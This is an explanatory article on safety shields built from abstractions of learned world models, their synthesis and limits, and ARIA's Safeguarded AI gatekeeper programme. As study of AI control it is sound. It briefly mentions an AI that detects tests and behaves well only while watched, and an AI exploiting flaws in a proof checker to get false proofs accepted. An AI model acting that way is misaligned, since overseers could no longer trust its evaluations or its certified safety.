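# Can safety shields built from abstractions of learned world models serve as gatekeepers for general-purpose AI agents?

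## What shields and gatekeepers are, and how a shield is built from a learned model

A shield is a program that sits between an AI agent and whatever the agent acts on. The agent proposes an action, and the shield checks whether that action could lead to a breach of a stated safety rule. If so, the shield blocks the action or substitutes a safe one. The agent can be a black box, such as a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, because the shield relies on a separate description of how the surroundings respond to actions.

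Researchers have tested shields on simulated cars, simulated satellites and grid-world games. In all of these, the agent chooses from a fairly short list of actions, and a few measured quantities are enough to determine whether it is in danger. General-purpose AI agents, by contrast, write code, send messages and deal with people. Whether anyone can build shields for them is disputed, and the dispute depends on a few technical terms.

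A *world model* describes how the environment responds to actions. It may be a set of equations written by an engineer or a neural network trained on recordings of the environment. Most work on shields represents it as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The *Markov assumption* is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

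A realistic world model usually has infinitely many states, since a temperature or a position can take any value in a range. An *abstraction* is a simplified, finite version of the model that treats many real situations as one *abstract state*. An abstract state is often a cell of a grid over the measured quantities, but it can also be a combination of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the valve is open" or "the agent has write permission". Grouping situations loses detail, so the abstraction must err on the side of caution to preserve safety. A *sound abstraction* includes every outcome that the real system can produce, and perhaps some that it cannot, so whatever is safe in the abstraction is safe in reality.

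The *specification* is the formal statement of what must not happen, or of how improbable it must be. Shields enforce *safety properties*, which are rules where an observer can recognise any violation at a definite moment. "Never delete the logs" is a safety property, because once the agent deletes the logs, it has broken the rule and nothing it does later can change that. "Eventually send the report" is not, because however long the agent has waited, it could still send the report later. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a notation that adds operators like "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.

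In the guaranteed-safe AI proposals and the UK's ARIA Safeguarded AI programme, a *gatekeeper* is a safeguard that lets an AI system act only where a checked argument shows the risk to be acceptably low. The term is wider than *shield*, since a shield is one mechanism that might do this job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three ingredients for such an argument: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a *certificate*, which is evidence for the safety claim in a form that a simple, trusted program can check.

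### Where shields come from

The mathematics behind shields predates the name. In 1987, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control for systems that change through discrete events, such as factories and protocols. A supervisor watches these events and can disable some of them but not others, such as a machine breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham showed how to compute the supervisor that keeps the system within its rules while disabling as little as possible.

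*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield proper, for hardware. One example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with pedestrian buttons, car sensors and algorithms that optimise traffic flow, but the critical rules are few. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must never pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. A shield attached to the controller's output enforces these rules and otherwise leaves the output alone. If the controller signals green for both roads, the shield turns one of them red. It does not hold every light at red permanently, because that would be safe but would stop all traffic.

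Much of the research still pursues this second demand, minimum interference, by trying to make shields more permissive. A shield's *permissiveness* is the extent to which it allows actions that are in fact safe.

Earlier methods of run-time enforcement halted a misbehaving program or delayed its actions until they proved harmless. A traffic light cannot halt or delay its signals, so Bloem and colleagues required the shield to correct an output immediately, without knowing what inputs will follow.

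*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents make mistakes while they learn, and in a physical system those mistakes have physical consequences. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (a *pre-shield*), or afterwards, by overriding an unsafe choice (a *post-shield*).

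A post-shield works on an agent that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, however, a post-shield can leave it with no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. This happens when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the training algorithm credits the resulting reward to the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and conclude that the shield must stay in place after training. They point out that even punishing unsafe proposals during training doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will stop making them.

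All of these shields were designed to rule out violations entirely. Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small chance of a violation, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) and a 2020 conference paper. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how close to the safest an action must be. The shield allows only the safest actions at 1 and every action at 0.

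### Blocking at run time and proving beforehand

The established alternative to a shield is a proof that the design is safe. Model checking examines every possible run of a design and either shows that all runs satisfy the specification or finds one that breaks it. This gives certainty before deployment and requires no further computation afterwards. But model checking needs the complete design, and the computation can become infeasible when the design is complex. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for designs that are incomplete or too complex to check, and for components bought from a third party whose source code the buyer never sees.

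A shield leaves the agent unverified and controls only which of its proposed actions are carried out. The proof is about the shield and the world model. It shows that, for any sequence of proposals, the actions the shield allows keep the modelled environment within the specification. Because this holds for any agent, the proof still applies after the agent is retrained or replaced. Bloem and colleagues saw this as a way to simplify certification, since an inspector would only have to certify the shield or the procedure that generated it.

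Shielding has drawbacks at run time. The shield needs to know the state of the environment at every step, it needs a safe alternative whenever it blocks an action, and its interventions can keep the agent from completing its task. A proof about the agent itself has none of these drawbacks. The two approaches are compatible, though. Dalrymple and colleagues apply their guarantee to an AI agent together with the hardware and software around it, so an unverified agent behind a verified shield could in principle qualify.

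### How the synthesis works

*Synthesis* is the automatic construction of the shield from a world model and a specification. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) carry out the whole process from raw data in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, and the account below largely follows that paper.

Building a shield from a learned model begins with recordings of the system's state, the action taken and the state one time step later. A learning algorithm uses these to estimate the function *f* that maps a state and an action to the next state. A guarantee also requires a bound on the estimate's error, because single best estimates generally carry statistical errors that compromise the shield (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Reed and Lahijanian use Gaussian process regression, which returns a prediction with a measure of uncertainty, and combine it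 with a neural network to improve the predictions. For a chosen small δ, they can then state that the prediction lies within a distance ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound assumes that *f* is smooth in a particular technical sense and that random disturbances stay within a known maximum. The user must also supply in advance a number that limits how irregular *f* can be.

The algorithm then divides the range of possible states into a grid of finitely many cells, drawing the boundaries so that each cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Everything outside the modelled range becomes one additional cell, which usually counts as unsafe.

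For each cell *q* and each action *a*, the algorithm then computes Reach(*q*, *a*), the set of all cells the system might be in one step later. It applies the learned function to the whole cell, widens the result by the error bound and the largest disturbance, and lists every cell that the widened region touches, including any unsafe cell touched only at a corner. Overestimating the reachable cells in this way makes the abstraction sound.

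Now the shield has to plan ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a place from which disaster is unavoidable. The example that Alshiekh and colleagues give is a car heading for a cliff: it must brake long before the edge, while nothing visible has yet gone wrong. The algorithm deals with this by elimination. It starts with the set *S* of all safe cells and strikes out every cell in which no action is certain to stay inside the set. That makes the set smaller, so some actions that looked safe a moment ago now lead outside it, and further cells may have to go. In symbols:

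W₀ = S

Wₖ₊₁ = { q ∈ Wₖ : there is an action a with Reach(q, a) ⊆ Wₖ }

With finitely many cells this must stop, since every pass either removes at least one cell or changes nothing. The set *W* that is left satisfies the fixed-point equation

W = { q ∈ S : there is an action a with Reach(q, a) ⊆ W }

and it is the largest set that does. (The empty set satisfies the equation too, which is why "largest" matters.) In the language of games, *W* is the winning region of a contest between the shield and an environment that always picks the worst outcome the model permits.

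The shield itself is then a table that lists, for every cell in *W*, the permitted actions:

Allowed(q) = { a : Reach(q, a) ⊆ W }

All the heavy computation happens once, in advance. At run time, a small function maps the current observation to a cell, and the program looks up that cell. Safety follows by induction, because any permitted action taken in *W* keeps the system in *W*, where at least one action is always permitted. The shield is also no stricter than its model requires. It blocks an action only if, in the model, the environment could then force a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

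### A tank with three cells, then six

For example, an agent might control a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 3 metres, using two actions, "fill" and "drain". The learned model predicts that "fill" adds 1 metre and "drain" removes 1 metre, but each prediction can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, so either action changes the level by between 0.8 and 1.2 metres.

If the tank is divided into three one-metre cells, the level in the middle cell can be anything from 1 to 2. Filling from there leads to a level between 1.8 and 3.2, so the tank may overflow. Draining leads to a level between −0.2 and 1.2, so the tank may run dry. Since neither action is certain to be safe, the algorithm removes the cell. On the next pass, it removes the bottom cell, because draining there may run the tank dry and filling leads to a level between 0.8 and 2.2, which includes the middle cell that was already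 removed. It removes the top cell by the same reasoning. No cells are left, so no shield exists.

The tank has not changed, and it is perfectly easy to operate. The trouble is that the middle cell lumps together a level of 1.1, at which one must fill, with a level of 1.9, at which one must drain. Cells of half a metre keep them apart:

| Level (m) | After "fill" (m) | After "drain" (m) | Allowed |
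|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.7 | −1.2 to −0.3 | fill |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 2.2 | −0.7 to 0.2 | fill |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.7 | −0.2 to 0.7 | fill |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.3 to 3.2 | 0.3 to 1.2 | drain |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2.8 to 3.7 | 0.8 to 1.7 | drain |
| 2.5 to 3 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 1.3 to 2.2 | drain |

Every cell now has a safe action, so the first pass removes nothing and the algorithm stops. The shield allows "fill" below 1.5 metres and "drain" at or above that level.

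This shield is safe but leaves the agent no choice, partly because the grid is coarse. Draining at 1.3 metres would be safe, since the level would end between 0.1 and 0.5. The shield blocks it because the same cell contains 1.1, from which a drain could empty the tank. With thirty cells, each 0.1 metres wide, the shield would allow both actions anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8 metres. Finer cells make the shield more permissive but require more computation, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that the model tracks.

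A finer grid cannot make up for an inaccurate model, however. If the model's error could exceed half a metre, then at a level of 1.5 metres a fill might overflow the tank and a drain might empty it. The algorithm would have to remove that level on any grid, and the removals would spread until no levels remained. So when synthesis finds no safe states, the engineer cannot tell from that result alone whether the cells are too coarse, the model is too uncertain, or the system cannot be kept safe.

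Some rules also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues describe another tank, which holds 100 litres and has an inflow valve that must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on how long ago the valve last moved as well as on the water level. The solution is to translate the specification into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the relevant history, and to run the elimination on pairs of automaton and abstraction states. Their tank has 602 such pairs. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second.

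### When some risk is unavoidable

In many systems, every action has some chance of leading to a violation. A shield that allows only actions that are certain to be safe then blocks nearly everything, because it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation the same as a certain one. The probabilistic version of the synthesis replaces membership in *W* with a number *V(q)*, which bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe cell from *q* when the agent acts as safely as it can.

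The model has to supply probabilities for this. Because they come from data, Reed and Lahijanian give each one as an interval, from the lowest value compatible with the error bound to the highest. An MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is an *interval MDP*. The algorithm that computes *V* is value iteration. It sets V₀(q) to 1 for unsafe cells and to 0 for all others, and then repeatedly updates the safe cells:

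Vₖ₊₁(q) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(q′ | q, a) · Vₖ(q′)

The sum runs over all cells q′ that may come next. The maximum is over the probabilities *p* that the intervals permit, which gives the worst case, and the minimum is over the available actions, which gives the safest one. After *k* rounds, Vₖ(q) bounds the chance that the safest behaviour reaches an unsafe cell within *k* steps. For longer horizons, the rounds continue until the values settle. The values approach the true figure from below, so stopping early would understate the risk.

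*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) turns such values into a shield in what is now the common way. It defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk does not exceed a threshold, such as 5 per cent over the next 15 steps. In one experiment, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping sideways. Shields with thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent kept the number of falls small and helped the agent reach high reward early in training. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

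The threshold limits the risk of each action, calculated on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so the overall risk can exceed it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In the third, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is unavoidable. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent. The gamble in the first state has a calculated risk of 19 per cent (10 for the gamble itself, plus a tenth of the remaining 90 for the third state), so the shield allows it. The gamble in the second state has the same calculated risk, so the shield allows that too. An agent that takes both gambles meets disaster with a probability of 27.1 per cent.

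Reed and Lahijanian's method avoids this. Their value iteration assumes that the agent takes the riskiest action the shield still permits, whereas the usual value iteration assumes the safest. Whenever an action's value reaches the limit, they delete the action and restart the iteration. In the three-state chain, this removes the gamble in the first state and keeps the total risk to at most 19 per cent. But it removes that gamble for every agent, including one that would have taken it and then acted safely, whose total risk would also have been 19 per cent.

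Heck and colleagues prove that some such loss is inevitable. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room contains a fatal action and a harmless one. The specification tolerates a 50 per cent chance of death, so an agent may choose the fatal action in one room but not in both. When an agent chooses the fatal action in the room it reaches, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action would restrict some agents that meet the specification, but never blocking it would allow others to exceed the limit. More generally, for any tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent unrestricted. Reed and Lahijanian describe their own shield as maximally permissive, but given this theorem, that cannot mean it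 allows every safe way of behaving.

A shield can still be designed to err towards permissiveness or towards safety. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield that keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and intervenes once the total exceeds the limit. It never blocks a safe agent, but it can let an unsafe one through because it assumes the best case for everything it has not observed. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst case and guarantees the limit. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than the old zero-risk shield did, while the optimistic one stopped only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third shield did better. It begins strict and, between episodes, adds permissions for behaviour it has observed, provided the total risk stays within the limit. This shield guarantees safety throughout and was markedly more permissive, but it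 must store a large number of recorded histories.

### What this looks like on real dynamics

Reed and Lahijanian tested their method on two systems, allowing at most a 5 per cent chance of a violation. One was a nonlinear system with two state variables and 1,000 recorded transitions for each of its modes. Building the abstraction took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. They simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting points, and no shielded run violated the specification. In the most elaborate version, the agent had to travel back and forth between a wet area and a charging station without arriving wet, and the shield allowed it to do so.

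The other system was an Earth-observing satellite in a high-fidelity simulator. It had 35 actions, mostly different imaging targets, and six state variables, including battery power and the speed of the reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft. The abstraction had 51,450 cells and took 17 hours to build, while the shield took under five minutes. When a thousand simulated satellites acted at random without the shield, all of them failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because they lacked power. With the shield, all thousand completed ten orbits.

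The proof behind this result covers only two minutes, because the specification was "remain safe for the next two time steps" and each step was one minute. The ten-orbit record is good experimental evidence, but the proof does not extend that far. For 20.4 per cent of the cells, the algorithm could not find an action that met even the two-step requirement. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe actions anywhere, much as in the tank with three cells. They suspect the cause was the choice of state variables, which included how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction.

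### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantees above are proved for a model, and they carry over to the world only under certain conditions. One is that the abstraction must be sound, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do. If the system does something the model excludes, the proof does not cover what follows. In the game constructed by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the shield, so that the shield need not prepare for events the abstraction treats as impossible. After such an observation the shield permits every action, so it stops providing protection once the model turns out to be wrong.

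A shield built from a learned model is sound only with some probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that learns a family of MDPs and computes a shield that is safe for all of them, so that with high confidence it is safe for the true MDP. Such guarantees weaken as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

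The specification must also be correct and rule out the harms that people care about. Its *coverage* is the share of those harms that it rules out. The satellite's shield constrained only power and wheel speed, so it didn't guard against other ways to lose or misuse a satellite. Its proof would still have been valid if the engineers had specified the wrong power level.

The shield must also identify which abstract state the system is in. If the gauge on the three-metre tank shows 1.4 metres when the true level is 1.9, the shield permits a fill that may take the water to 3.1. Delayed observations cause a similar problem. By the time the shield receives a car's position, the car may be in any of several places, and an action has to be safe in all of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the classical construction to handle such delays and tests the result in a driving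 simulator.

Finally, a safe action must always be available. The construction ensures this inside *W*, but the system has to start there, and a disturbance larger than the model allows can push it out. Probabilistic shields run into this problem more often, because a state may have no action with a risk below the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous and have the shield fall back on the least risky actions available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does nearly the same, but also allows actions within a set margin of the safest. With either method, the threshold no longer holds in that state. It helps a great deal if the agent can always safely stop and do nothing, which may be possible for a robot in an empty warehouse but not for a car in the fast lane.

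## The case that shields can grow into gatekeepers

Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield tracks six state variables, and its proof covers two minutes. Those who think the method can go much further expect AI systems to do most of the modelling and proving, so that engineers don't have to write ever larger models by hand. People would audit the parts that no program can check.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) both make this case. *Safeguarded AI* is the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was also a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

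Both start by criticising how AI companies test their models. Companies ask a model many questions, or have skilled people try to make it misbehave, and release it if they find few failures. Dalrymple objects that such tests can reveal a problem but give little evidence about prompts nobody tried. Users can also build released models into larger programs, which creates far more situations than any test covers. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

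The founding thesis asks for a statement of this form instead:

for every condition C in the family I: P(unsafe outcome | system, C) ≤ p

Here *I* is a stated and possibly infinite family of conditions the system may encounter, and *p* is the tolerated risk. If the family is infinite, no finite number of trials can establish that the risk stays within *p* under every condition. Establishing that requires a proof, and a proof about effects in the world requires a model of the world.

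### From a draft model to a checked proof

In Dalrymple's workflow, several copies of a frontier AI model, each fine-tuned for a different job, help experts write a mathematical model of the place where the final system will work. One copy might extract equations from scientific papers while another fits the mathematical model to measurements. Each copy proposes changes as patches to a shared repository, and people audit every patch. Meanwhile, groups with a stake in the outcome deliberate about acceptable risks, which become the specification.

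A modified form of reinforcement learning then trains the network that will be deployed, with the goal of making it both capable and easy to verify. Another AI searches for a proof that this network meets the specification in the model, and a small, formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the result. If the proof fails, the situations in which the network broke the specification can be used as new training data. People still decide whether to deploy a network that has been proven to meet the specification.

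The workflow limits the AI systems that help with modelling to roughly human ability, but the proof search and the deployed system may be strongly superhuman. This division makes sense because people have to understand the model and the specification, while the checker can verify a proof that no person could follow.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker versions of each ingredient and rank them. Among world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, a set of probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is level 4. Specifications run up to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8 out of 10, though their definition also covers risk estimates that only approach a true bound as computation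 increases.

### Checking is cheaper than finding

The workflow depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may take an enormous search. Checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a few hundred lines of human-written code can do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A correct checker would reject a false proof whatever its source, so a deceptive AI could waste its users' time but could not get a false theorem accepted.

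Classical shields already have this property. The elimination algorithm needs repeated passes over the cells to find the set *W*, but a single pass is enough to check the finished table. The checker confirms that every listed cell is safe, has at least one permitted action, and has no permitted action that leads outside the list. It doesn't have to confirm that *W* is the largest such set, because a smaller set that passes is equally safe, though stricter. An untrusted AI could therefore produce the table by any method.

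For the water tank with six cells, this takes six checks. A table with the satellite's 51,450 cells and 35 actions could need up to 1.8 million checks, still easy for a computer. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so checking every cell eventually becomes as infeasible as the search. The argument that relies on checking being easy therefore holds only if the certificate is much smaller than the abstraction, such as a formula that covers millions of cells at once. Some systems may have no such formula, or an AI may be unable to find one.

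The checker must also be correct. ARIA invites teams to verify the proof-checking software itself, because an AI under pressure to find proofs will find any flaw that lets a false one through. Even a correct checker can't establish whether the theorem is about the right thing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, accepts that as proof becomes automatic, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

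### Who does the work

Formal verification has stayed rare largely because it takes so much skilled labour. According to ARIA's call, the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The call puts CompCert, a verified compiler, at six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is already reducing this labour. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three languages for writing verified programs. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf language models produced a program with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved a good deal since, so current ones would probably score higher.

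This is good evidence about programming and proving, but the benchmark supplied the specifications. A gatekeeper needs someone to write both the specification and the world model, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, whose steps can involve chance. People could audit these programs by reading them. The main difficulty Dalrymple and colleagues foresee is making these world models predict accurately.

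The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes one of its projects, in which a team is modelling pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising applications. Much of what such a model must contain is known only to the people who run the supply chain, so somebody would still have to ask them even if an AI drafted the equations faster.

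Auditing may become the next bottleneck, since AI can write models faster than people can read them. Ammann's thesis devotes a strand of research to developing tools that would show auditors hidden assumptions and odd cases, so that a small team could oversee many AI agents.

### Building the model from parts

Even with unlimited labour, a single model of a complicated system would be too large to analyse. A system of ten components, each with ten states, has ten billion joint states. If engineers can verify each component separately, they only have to check a hundred states.

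The usual way to do this is to give each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Suppose one tank drains into another. An engineer proves that the first never releases more than 2 litres a second, and separately that the second never overflows if it receives no more than that. Together, the two proofs show that the second tank never overflows, without anyone having to list the combinations of levels in both tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that infer such contracts automatically, which matters because many AI components come without any specification.

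How far this extends is a research question. One problem the 2024 thesis listed for theorists was how to construct a safety proof for a whole system from the safety proofs of its parts. Ammann describes the programme's answer as a bet on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. The hope is that one framework can represent differential equations, Markov processes, computer programs and neural networks, and let people connect them.

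Contracts are most useful where the parts affect each other through a few known channels, as tanks do through a pipe. The interactions in Dalrymple's own example are harder to anticipate, because a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Someone who modelled the power grid in an ordinary year might not have included any way for an epidemic to affect it. Composition makes it easier to reason about the connections that the modellers have included, but the modellers still have to identify those connections.

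### One application at a time

A gatekeeper needs to model only a small part of the world, which partly answers the common objection that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will be used. For example, the world model for an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to relate molecular structure to disease, but it can leave out the stock market. The specification can also cover the whole system rather than each component. For instance, engineers can formally require that a car not hit pedestrians even though they cannot formally define what it means to recognise one correctly.

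People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They propose that the model instead list things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the proof hold for all of them. A classical shield treats its environment the same way, and it likewise permits fewer actions. If the list includes everything a person might really do, few actions may be safe in every case.

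They have two further replies to the objection. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is true, but it doesn't show that the explicit assumptions will be good enough. The other is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. But such a model could exist inside a neural network without anyone being able to write it down in a form that people can audit. An AI can also do great harm by mistake, without a reliable plan.

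There is also a limit to what the model can leave out. By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, it should cover all the potential future effects of the AI system that bear on the specification. That is demanding but bounded for a DNA screener, but when an assistant may write any program or message and its specification forbids harm in general, it is hard to name anything the model could safely omit. The argument for narrow models is therefore an argument for many separate gatekeepers. Dalrymple calls the workflow "universal" in the sense that the same procedure could produce a gatekeeper for each of many applications.

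### Any agent behind the gate

A shield's proof holds for any agent, which would be very useful when new models appear every few weeks. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise accept any AI system, however it was made and whether or not anyone can interpret it, provided that the verifier can establish the guarantee. They expect most of the work to be done once, when people write the specification and develop the verification methods, after which each new AI system would take much less work to verify.

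They also explain why modelling the world may be easier than understanding the agent. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Someone who wants to guarantee that it never makes an illegal move would do better to check its moves against the rules than to study its strategy. They add that only experience can show in which fields the world is simpler than the agent. Chess is an especially favourable case, since its rules are complete and everyone knows them.

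The workflow in the 2024 thesis doesn't fully share this advantage, because its proof covers one trained network and a new network needs a new proof. Only a run-time check, such as a shield, has a guarantee that carries over unchanged to a new network. Even then, all of the agent's actions must pass through the shield, and the guarantee depends on the model and the specification. A stronger agent is more likely to find gaps in either. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this for specifications, which they say may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning.

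### Where abstraction and shields come in

Both ARIA theses call for a modelling language that allows infinite state spaces, and neither proposes to turn the world into a large table of cells. The only condition is that the space be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces can cover it. In ordinary space, a compact set is closed and bounded. The real number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.

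A footnote to Dalrymple's thesis describes finite abstraction as a method of proof. Induction and case analysis would reduce an unbounded state space to finitely many claims, each about one compact region, and a separate numerical certificate would prove each claim. The regions can be large, because a certificate can use a formula to cover a region that a grid would divide into thousands of cells. The idea is promising, but the footnote cites only some early work as evidence that it can be done.

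That thesis lists shields as only one of three possible ways to train a system that can pass verification. Using a shield in training as it describes requires a check that is sound, fast enough to run in real time, and differentiable, meaning that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network would alter the result. Dalrymple warns that this combination may be infeasible for any nontrivial world model, though he would welcome a breakthrough. The warning applies only partly to an ordinary shield, which can override an agent's actions without being differentiable, but making the check both sound and fast is still hard.

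Another of the three ways is closer to a run-time gatekeeper. It uses a *backup controller*, a simple program that only brings the system back to safety. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup controller could very likely still recover afterwards. If the check passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over immediately. The previous step's check has already shown that this controller can very likely recover, so safety follows by induction, as it does for a shield.

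The water tank shows why a run-time check can be better than a table. Suppose the backup controller is the six-cell shield, which on its own blocks draining at 1.3 metres because its cells are too coarse. A run-time check can use the exact level. It permits draining at 1.3 metres because the backup controller can still refill the tank afterwards. At 1.1 metres the tank might run dry, so the check fails and the backup controller fills the tank instead. A coarse abstraction is enough to prove the backup controller safe, and the agent still gets almost as much freedom as a very fine grid would give it.

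Ammann keeps this design in the second thesis, where engineers certify a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller as one system. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar design in which the monitor also looks for signs that the world model is wrong. This would address a weakness of shields, which stop protecting once reality contradicts the abstraction. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a time limit, after which the system must pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

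All of this depends on having a safe state to return to. Power grids and aircraft have known emergency procedures, but it is less clear what a backup controller would do after an agent has sent an email or published code.

### What ARIA set out to demonstrate

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped to show a convincing proof of concept "in at least one narrow domain" by the end of the programme. Possible domains included balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain and optimising clinical trials. The AI would either advise people or control a system directly, and it would have to outperform existing methods. Deployment would come after the proof. Dalrymple did not promise a shield over every action of a general-purpose agent, which the word "gatekeeper" may suggest.

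The criteria for choosing a domain also selected the problems on which the method is most likely to work. Scientists should already understand the domain in outline and be able to measure it, small errors in the starting conditions should not ruin the predictions, and an existing method should be available for comparison. The difficulty should come mainly from how many parts the system has. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but success would be only limited evidence about less orderly problems.

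The larger ambition was political. Dalrymple models the choice between safe and mainstream AI development as a game between two players. A catastrophic accident counts as 0, and winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident counts as 1. He assumes that mainstream development has a 50 per cent chance of an accident and safe development a 0.6 per cent chance. If the programme succeeds, the expected payoffs are as follows:

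| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choosing mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe development, neither gains by switching, but the same is true if both choose the mainstream. The safe outcome therefore requires the players to agree. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, but the need for agreement is why the thesis set out to build an international scientific consensus as well as the technology.

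### The change of course

*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that by April 2025 nine teams across the UK were working on possible applications, two of them led from Oxford. In the machine-learning strand, which was to follow, a single institution would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers.

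ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and that ARIA would more likely than not select none of the applicants. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the strand went to the mathematical tools instead.

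ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, although projects already under way could finish. On its web page, ARIA gives a further reason for the decision. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface, but this assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says turned out to be wrong.

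Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Ammann writes in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One example target in ARIA's call is software that manages access to a private network. The team would prove that only authorised devices can reach the resources that policy allows them, and that this remains true whenever a device joins, changes its key or loses access. The proof works by induction, as it does for a shield, but the steps come from the program's code, so nobody has to learn them from data.

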